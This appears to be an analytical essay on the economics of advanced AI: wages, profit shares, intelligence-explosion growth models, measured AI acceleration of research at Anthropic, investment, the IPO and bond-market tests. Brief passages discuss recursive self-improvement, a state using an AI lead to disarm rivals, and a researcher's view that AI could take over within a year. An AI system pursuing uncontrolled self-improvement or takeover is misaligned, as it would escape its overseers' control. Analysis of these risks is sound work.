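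If there is no limit to how complex human work can get, there may always be work that machines can't yet do, and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, even though output can keep growing, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Wages may even start to fall before machines can do everything, if automation runs far enough ahead of investment. Korinek and Suh consider scenarios in which AGI arrives in about twenty years and in about five, and the shorter one leaves much less time for the investment that supports wages.

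After such a collapse, the gains would go to people who own machines or things that machines cannot make more of, such as land. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that the economy could get stuck in a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". To slow job losses, he proposes that governments take measures such as paying employers to avoid layoffs. He accepts that this would be inefficient because AI's productivity gains would probably make up for it. This is a mild restraint on deployment, and he justifies it partly by the large gains he expects from AI.

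Somebody who lives on a salary could therefore believe every word of the optimistic forecasts and still want AI to arrive slowly.

### Who keeps the gain

If thinking were free, AI companies would earn nothing from it. In practice they would charge for it, and how much they could charge would depend on competition.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2.2% of what society gained from innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that an innovator at first keeps around 7% of the gain, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors catch up.

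If AI companies also kept 2.2% of the value they created, Acemoglu's gain of about $780 billion a year worldwide would add only $17 billion a year to their profits. A 19% rise in world output would add about $490 billion a year, and Russell's tenfold rise would add almost $15 trillion.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over many innovations, and AI companies might do better than average. Few firms can afford to train the most capable systems, so customers may have little choice. A company with a much better AI than anyone else's could also keep it for itself and compete with its former customers by running its own law firm or drug company. If AI comes to do AI research, the leader's advantage might grow instead of shrinking as it normally would.

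AI developers might also do worse. Customers can often switch between AI models easily, and some developers let anyone download their models for free. Chip makers, electricity suppliers and governments will also want a share. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Amodei favours progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. Kahn adds that Anthropic and most other companies that only build models were still hugely unprofitable in January 2026, though young companies that invest heavily often are.

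The companies' share of the gain may matter more to Amodei's trap than the total. By Nordhaus's figure, about 98% of the gain would go to everyone else, but it would be spread over billions of people, few of whom would campaign against a year's delay. A handful of companies expecting to split $490 billion a year would have a strong reason to campaign against it.

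## Why do some expect an intelligence explosion, and what would it do to growth?

An AI that does AI research might lead to a better AI, whereas one that drafts contracts only saves a law firm money. If the research AI's successor is also better at research, the gains could build on one another, and an estimate based on today's wages would leave out most of them.

### From Good to the economists

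In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

A machine that improves itself might not do so at an accelerating rate, because later improvements may be harder to find. If each improvement makes the next one twice as hard to find, but makes the machine only 10% better at finding it, progress slows down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a machine gets by using its intelligence to improve itself.

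Economists first derived very fast growth without assuming an intelligence explosion. In the late 1990s Robin Hanson built a growth model in which computers at first help workers and eventually take over most of their jobs. The economy can then manufacture its own workforce, and growth becomes at least ten times faster, even though the model takes the pace of technological progress as given. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones let AI automate research as well as production. They worked out under what conditions growth would keep accelerating, and showed that a few essential tasks that resist automation could prevent it.

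### The growth equation

Much of this work uses an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology. In AI research it usually means algorithmic efficiency, so *A* doubles when a new method halves the computing power ("compute") needed to train an equally capable model. *R* is research effort, which includes researchers, the compute they use for experiments and any AI that helps them. The constant *c* only sets the units.

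The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. Doubling *R* doubles the pace of progress if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5. *λ* may be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the pace of progress unless research effort rises. There is good evidence that *β* is above zero in most industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

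Now suppose AI does the research, and *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Progress speeds up if *λ* exceeds *β*, slows down if *β* exceeds *λ*, and keeps a steady pace if they are equal. When *λ* − *β* is 0.25, each doubling of *A* takes 0.84 of the time that the last one took. When it is −0.25, each takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time is as follows:

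| Rise in *A* | *λ* − *β* = 0.25 | *λ* − *β* = 0 | *λ* − *β* = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.6 years | 5 years | 7.3 years |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 5.2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| About 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 6.1 years | 20 years | 164 years |

With *λ* − *β* at 0.25, each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 6.3 years (1 + 0.84 + 0.84² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.84) ≈ 6.3). The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth, which is not in itself an explosion. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of savings that earn 1% a year.

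Progress can't become infinite in 6.3 years, so the equation must stop being accurate before that point. Long before then, AI researchers would run short of chips and electricity, and factories and power stations take years to build. Experiments also take time to run. Some algorithms have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as good. Physics also limits how much computation a given amount of energy can do and how fast signals can travel. An explosion would therefore have to level off, though perhaps far above human ability.

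A loop that fizzles out can still produce a lot of progress first. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.75, and a company suddenly multiplies its research effort by 100 by running thousands of copies of its AI. Progress becomes ten times as fast, then slows with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, but it returns to its old pace only when algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient. If a doubling used to take a year, this takes less than five years. For judging how dangerous the next few years will be, the size of such a burst may matter more than whether *λ* exceeds *β*.

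### Faster AI and faster growth

Even an enormous speed-up in AI research could leave the economy growing at its usual rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities are easier to train because a computer can check the results, such as whether a training run got faster. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at nursing or running a building site.

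Something like this may be happening already. In July 2026, Noah Smith wrote in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion) that AI was solving famous mathematical problems while productivity growth was "nothing really amazing". Slightly more people were driving long-distance lorries than a decade earlier.

Forecasts of explosive growth depend on a feedback loop across the whole economy. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that such a loop operated for most of the past 10,000 years. More output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. AI that could replace workers would restore it, with machines taking the place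 of the extra people. Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible. The main objections are that growth in the richest countries has been steady for well over a century, that some essential tasks may always need people, and that research often has to wait for experiments in the physical world.

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper, which gave even odds, relies on a similar argument. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can roughly double its output, and new ideas raise output further. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, investment can increase both, and each round of investment more than pays for the next.

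The growth rate of such an economy depends on how quickly an AI worker earns enough to cover the cost of another. Suppose a robot and its chips cost $100,000 and earn $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owners spend 60% of the earnings on more robots, the robot workforce grows by 30% a year. If each robot earns only $10,000, the workforce grows by 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive.

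GATE, a 2025 model from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds a forecast of compute. In the model, investment buys compute, which lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. GATE assumes that enough compute can eventually automate every task, and that investors foresee the gains and act on them. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both GATE and the 2023 paper, so GATE gives the paper little independent support. The model also leaves out regulation and accidents, so it can show the possible gains from unrestrained development but not whether people would choose restraint.

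### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to measure whether AI progress already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. This required estimating *λ* ÷ *β*. When progress is steady, rising effort just offsets rising difficulty, so this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (*A*) divided by the growth rate of research effort (*R*). Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

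The remaining question is whether *R* rises in proportion to *A*. To answer it, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

So far each point seems to have added less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

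This answer is sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that AI training as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If that is right and research effort still triples, the ratio of *λ* to *β* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. In a July note for METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

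The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the 9% and 15% figures imply it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. Naam uses his own model, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. But putting his gap into Cunningham and colleagues' formula implies that AI has multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, rather than by four. Much of the disagreement may depend on how far one believes engineers who say AI has transformed their work.

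Noah Smith summarizes Naam's main reasons in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, and further progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has been getting more expensive. These diminishing returns are real, but *β* already accounts for them, so they alone don't show whether the loop will speed up or slow down.

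A METR experiment gives Naam some support. Programmers had competed to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% of speed-up had taken people about 16 hours of work. It then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, The Decoder reported.

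The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research much as it has at mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account it has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. He thinks that in AI research, as in mathematics, a machine can make progress by trying a great many fairly simple ideas without getting tired. If he is right, poor results on NanoGPT in the first half of 2026 may be a weak guide to how well AI will do research in 2027.

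### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Most of the direct evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's staff went from copying code snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

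A month before that, Anthropic's public risk report had described a large speed-up from AI, though one that still fell short of doubling the pace of research. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of improvement at about twice the earlier rate. These claims sound contradictory, but they concern different things:

| Source | Result | What it measures |
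|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, August | 26% | Share of AI research work that Claude leads |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| METR's review, October | About 2 times | How fast Anthropic's models improve, for whatever reason, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Staff polls and interviews in METR's review | About 12 times | How much more productive staff feel with the best internal model |

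METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than 2, so Anthropic's statement and METR's estimate can both be true.

Anthropic's public statement was still on the low side. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. It said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, since Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models between August and October, and METR's estimate relies partly on models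 the public has never seen.

METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

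Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and says it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which are close to what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities.

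If METR is right about the scores, the pace of algorithmic progress has probably more than doubled. Scores rise with better algorithms and more compute, and METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not accelerate. Suppose that algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year while training compute grew fourfold, in line with the figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute still grew fourfold a year, algorithms would have to become about 28 times as efficient each year, so their efficiency would double three times as often as before. Better training data could account for some of this speedup.

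The twelvefold gain in the staff polls is harder to use, because METR drew it from informal polls and interviews, and people can get twelve times as much done on their own tasks without the company learning twelve times as much. The figure is double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If research effort really doubled while the score rose by less than about 4.5 points, the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the amount of code only so far. Part of the eightfold rise may therefore be code that nobody would have thought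 worth writing before.

A doubled pace would not prove that an explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and that a loop can start to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or AI companies could choose to stop.

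Naam's fourth reason now looks weak in Anthropic's case. His other reasons still hold, since METR's interviewees said most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than replacing them.

### A lead that grows

Whether the loop sustains itself matters for restraint mainly because of how it would affect a lead over rivals. Amodei, quoted by WPXI in November, said the US AI companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. In an ordinary industry, a company with a three-month lead would earn some extra money before its rivals caught up.

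Suppose two AI companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and the first doubling of *A* takes a year. After one year, the leader's algorithms are about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's for all three values of *λ* − *β* in the table of doublings. After six years, the ratio is 1.1 if *λ* − *β* is −0.25, still 1.2 if progress has been steady, and 12 if *λ* − *β* is 0.25. In the last case, the rival is still only three months behind, but efficiency now doubles several times in three months.

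However, this lead would not last by itself. If the leader reached a physical limit and stopped improving, its rival would reach the same limit three months later. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those three months to gain something the rival couldn't get afterwards. It could sell better AI and spend the income on scarce chips, which would speed up its research further. A state could use the time to disarm its rivals.

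The international relations scholar Rendall and co-authors Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that superintelligence could arrive quickly enough to give one state a decisive advantage. They also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who think that spies would soon erase any lead. Spying is a serious threat to a lasting advantage because a rival can copy an algorithm much faster than it can build a chip factory.

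Anthropic appears to take leaks seriously. It told METR that the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld the information because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might show others how to go faster. Withholding it protects the company's lead and, if he is right, also slows the race.

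If AI brings only the more modest gains, a pause mostly delays the money. A company that believes in an intelligence explosion may think it would permanently lose its place in the industry if it paused alone, and a government may fear losing its independence. A pause that bound every rival would remove most of that fear, and some of the people who expect the fastest progress want one. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants developers to pause until they are much better at securing AI and at making it do what people intend.

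## Do investors and forecasters expect gains on this scale?

What investors pay for AI is better evidence of what they expect than anything they say, because they can lose a fortune if they are wrong, while an economist who wrongly predicts explosive growth loses little. But the prices are hard to interpret, because someone who buys shares in an AI company may think that a modest success is nearly certain or that an enormous one is possible.

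### What the companies spend and earn

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets) for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The money now goes mostly to data centres and the chips inside them, but some of it is not for AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

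The figures for the revenue of the two leading AI developers vary a good deal in quality:

| Company and period | Revenue | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which auditors must check before a company can list |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Interim accounts, which normally need no audit |
| Anthropic, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion a year | The company's own "run rate", unaudited |
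| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $50 billion to $70 billion a year | Press reports from unnamed sources |

Anthropic's nine-month revenue was thirteen times what it was in the same months of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). The company calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a year of subscriptions at the current monthly level, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. It is a fair measure of current revenue but a poor predictor of next year's, because many customers can leave at any time.

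The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports OpenAI's revenue as $50 billion, citing a source who spoke to Reuters in October. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion a few weeks earlier. OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so outsiders can't tell which figure is right, or whether the two sources meant the same thing by revenue.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, about $94 billion of which was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors on terms that let them take shares instead of repayment, so the recorded value of this debt rose with the value of the company. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion.

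### What the listing price implies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after investors bought 980 million of them at $83 each in an initial public offering. The $81 billion total was the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Business partners including Google and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion counting only the shares already issued, and about $1.8 trillion including those that employees and others have a right to receive later.

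The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion, and would have to keep 40% to 50% of that revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. At the same margins, a valuation of $1.8 trillion would require revenue of roughly $640 billion to $840 billion. That is eight to ten times October's run rate, but only 0.5% to 0.7% of world output in 2025 and 2% to 4% of world spending on cognitive labour. Amodei's hypothetical company with 25% of the market for labour would earn about four times as much.

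The price is also consistent with a small chance of something much bigger. If Anthropic reached Amodei's $3 trillion, kept a quarter of it as profit, and was valued at twenty times its yearly profit, it would be worth $15 trillion. An investor who expected the company to be worth either that or nothing would accept a valuation of $1.8 trillion if they put the chance of success at 12%, or somewhat higher if success were years away. We can't tell from the share price alone which kind of investor set it.

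The Paypers reports that prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's fair value from up to $2 trillion in early October to $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and then to $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after a bad day for technology shares in November. The main American share indexes fell by 2% or more on the day of the listing, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes investors who doubted that spending on AI would pay off soon. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, which helped to sell the shares, don't expect Anthropic to take in more cash than it spends in a full year until 2030.

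### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is partly an advertisement, but a company can be sued over false statements in one, so vague optimism is safer than a precise forecast. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains plenty of optimism of this kind. It values the output of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion last year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. That figure is well above the $20 trillion to $30 trillion that wages suggest, and it is not a sales forecast.

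Anthropic also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that investment in AI will have a cumulative worldwide impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and says it thinks "the impact could be even greater". Spread over the six years from 2026 to 2031, the IDC figure is $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3% of world output. This is within McKinsey's old range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion and fits the first level of expectation, AI as a useful tool. Anthropic did not need to promise investors explosive growth, even though it was trying to sell $81 billion of shares.

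The prospectus does contain a hint of the fourth level. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. For an investor, recursive self-improvement could mean much larger returns, or it could just be a cost of staying in business.

Anthropic's payment commitments are firmer evidence than the earnings it hopes for. Press figures for its computing commitments have ranged from about $450 billion to $807 billion, mostly because reporters counted different contracts. The lowest, from The Wall Street Journal, covers only cloud computing agreements. The figure in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* came from an earlier, confidential draft that covered six partners. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch cite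 a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes a SpaceX deal that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Reporters had to calculate the total themselves because Anthropic had left it blank in October.

It has since filled in the blank. The 10 November version gives $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A slightly earlier version excluded $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under contracts with no fixed amount, which could bring the total above $1 trillion.

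Much of this is not due for years, and some payments are due as late as 2045. But $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, which is most of a year's revenue at October's pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic would have to keep growing to pay for these deals alone.

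These commitments make some kinds of restraint more expensive than others. If Anthropic delayed a release by itself, it would lose sales but still have to pay most of its bills. An industry-wide pause in training might cost it less at first, because it could sell customers the computing capacity it now uses for training. In the first half of 2026 it spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use, and it says customers want more computing power than it can supply. Shareholders would still be unhappy with a pause, because they have paid for growth that depends on better models. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry.

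### What it takes to earn a normal return

The spending by the four large technology companies can pay off without any rise in the growth rate. The standard formula for the yearly income that repays an investment with interest is:

yearly income = *K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

Here *K* is the sum invested, *r* the return investors want and *n* the number of years the equipment lasts. This example assumes an investment of $725 billion, a 10% return and a five-year life, which is reasonable for chips but too short for buildings. The companies then need $191 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take half of revenue, the companies need about $380 billion a year in revenue for five years.

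That pays for one year's spending. If they spend the same amount every year, then from the fifth year on they have five years' worth of equipment to pay for at once:

| | To repay 2026's spending | To repay the same spending every year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income needed, after running costs | $191 billion | $956 billion |
| Yearly revenue needed | $380 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| As a share of world output in 2025 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
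| As a share of world pay for cognitive labour | 1.3% to 1.9% | 6% to 10% |

Acemoglu's estimate is too low to support the right-hand column, because a gain of about $780 billion would not justify paying $1.9 trillion a year. Companies that plan to keep spending at this rate are therefore betting on a larger gain than he expects, unless much of the equipment turns out to be for something other than AI.

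They need not be betting on explosive growth. If AI did cognitive work at half the price of a human, it would have to take over 13% to 19% of today's cognitive labour to bring in $1.9 trillion. At a fifth of the price, as in Amodei's example, it would have to take over between a third and a half. Either outcome lies between the first level and the second. The investment could pay off even if the displaced workers found nothing else to do and world output hardly rose, because the revenue would come from wages employers no longer paid. High spending on AI is therefore good evidence that companies expect large private gains, but weak evidence that they expect the world to become much richer.

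The revenue needed to repay one year's spending depends on how long the equipment lasts. If it all lasted five years, repayment would take $380 billion a year. That would fall to $236 billion if it all lasted ten years, and rise to $583 billion if better chips made it obsolete in three.

### The interest-rate test

Share prices reflect what a few companies might earn. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to find out what investors expect for everyone. Their paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* sets out the method in full.

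People who expect to be ten times richer in 2045 have little reason to save for 2045, and people who expect to be dead have none. If enough investors came to believe either, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract what savings remained. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to enrich humanity or to destroy it. In its simplest form the relation is:

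real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *γ* × *g* + *δ*

*ρ* (rho) is how much people prefer money now to money later, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *γ* (gamma) is how fast an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. *δ* (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3% with growth of 2% and 31% with growth of 30%.

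Bond yields have not risen as they would if investors expected gains on this scale. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5% above inflation. Their yield had been negative in late 2021, but most of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. In 2023 Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse, within 30 years.

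The test is much better at ruling out that investors are confident of explosive growth than that they see a moderate chance of it. Suppose growth stays at 2% for twenty years and then might jump to 30% for the last ten years of a 30-year bond. For each dollar due at the end, a buyer sure of ordinary growth would pay 41 cents today, a buyer sure of the jump would pay about 2 cents, and a buyer who gave the jump a 10% chance would pay 37 cents. The repayment is valuable to the buyer almost entirely in futures where people are still fairly poor, so the explosive futures barely affect the price.

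| Chance of the jump | Real yield on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would also add only about a third of a percentage point to yields. Changes of that size are easy to miss because government deficits and central banks move yields by more. Yields of 2.5% therefore make it unlikely that investors generally expect explosive growth by mid-century, but many could still think it has a 10% chance.

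Changes in yields over a few days might reveal more than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. On a simple version of the theory, this means the releases led investors to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely.

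It would be odd if new AI models had made investors more pessimistic about growth. Investors may have expected better models, and prices respond to how a release compares with expectations. The number of releases is also small, other news came out in the same weeks, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's.

The theory itself also faces objections. The formula assumes that people's consumption will grow along with the economy, but a worker who expects to lose their job to AI has a reason to save more, which would push rates down. If AI invents things that rich people badly want, such as an extra thirty years of healthy life, people may value extra money as much as before even after incomes have multiplied. The few investors who expect explosive growth may be unable to move the large government bond market, where a bet against everyone else could take decades to pay off. A rise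 in rates would also be ambiguous, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions for data centres push rates up even if AI's prospects haven't changed.

### What forecasters expect

Surveys measure expectations more directly than market prices do, but the answers depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks. A year earlier, the same questions had produced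 dates of 2060 and 2164.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) in April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, based on AI's recent test results.

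Forecasts of growth are more cautious still. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters about the American economy. The economists' median forecast was about 2.5% growth a year, only slightly above the recent average. Even if AI advanced very rapidly, their median forecast was below 5%. The forecasters disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Many seem to expect weak links, like those Jones and Tonetti describe, to hold growth back.

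A few people decide whether to slow down, so their expectations matter more here than the median forecast. The heads of AI companies presumably expect more from AI than most people do, since people with high expectations are the most likely to found a company that builds it. Amodei's figure of 10–20% a year is several times what the median economist expects. Under Anthropic's share structure, he and his six co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, although a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The outside shareholders could not outvote the founders if they decided to train a more dangerous model, or decided not to.

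## How much risk would gains of this size justify?

Suppose one person with no rivals could decide for the whole world whether to build much more capable AI. This person could not excuse a risk by saying that somebody else would take it anyway. The only reason left to take it would be the gains, so the case shows how strong an incentive they are without competition.

### Consumption against survival

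In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones models a choice about AI that would make everyone much richer but might kill everyone. Whether the gains justify the risk depends on how much people value staying alive compared with consumption, meaning what they spend on goods and services.

Economists estimate the value of preventing a death from how people treat small risks, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, which is about the figure Jones uses. A 40-year-old American can expect to live roughly 40 more years, so each year is worth $250,000, or about six times the average annual consumption of about $40,000.

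The answer also depends on risk aversion, the *γ* in the interest-rate formula. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility). If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before.

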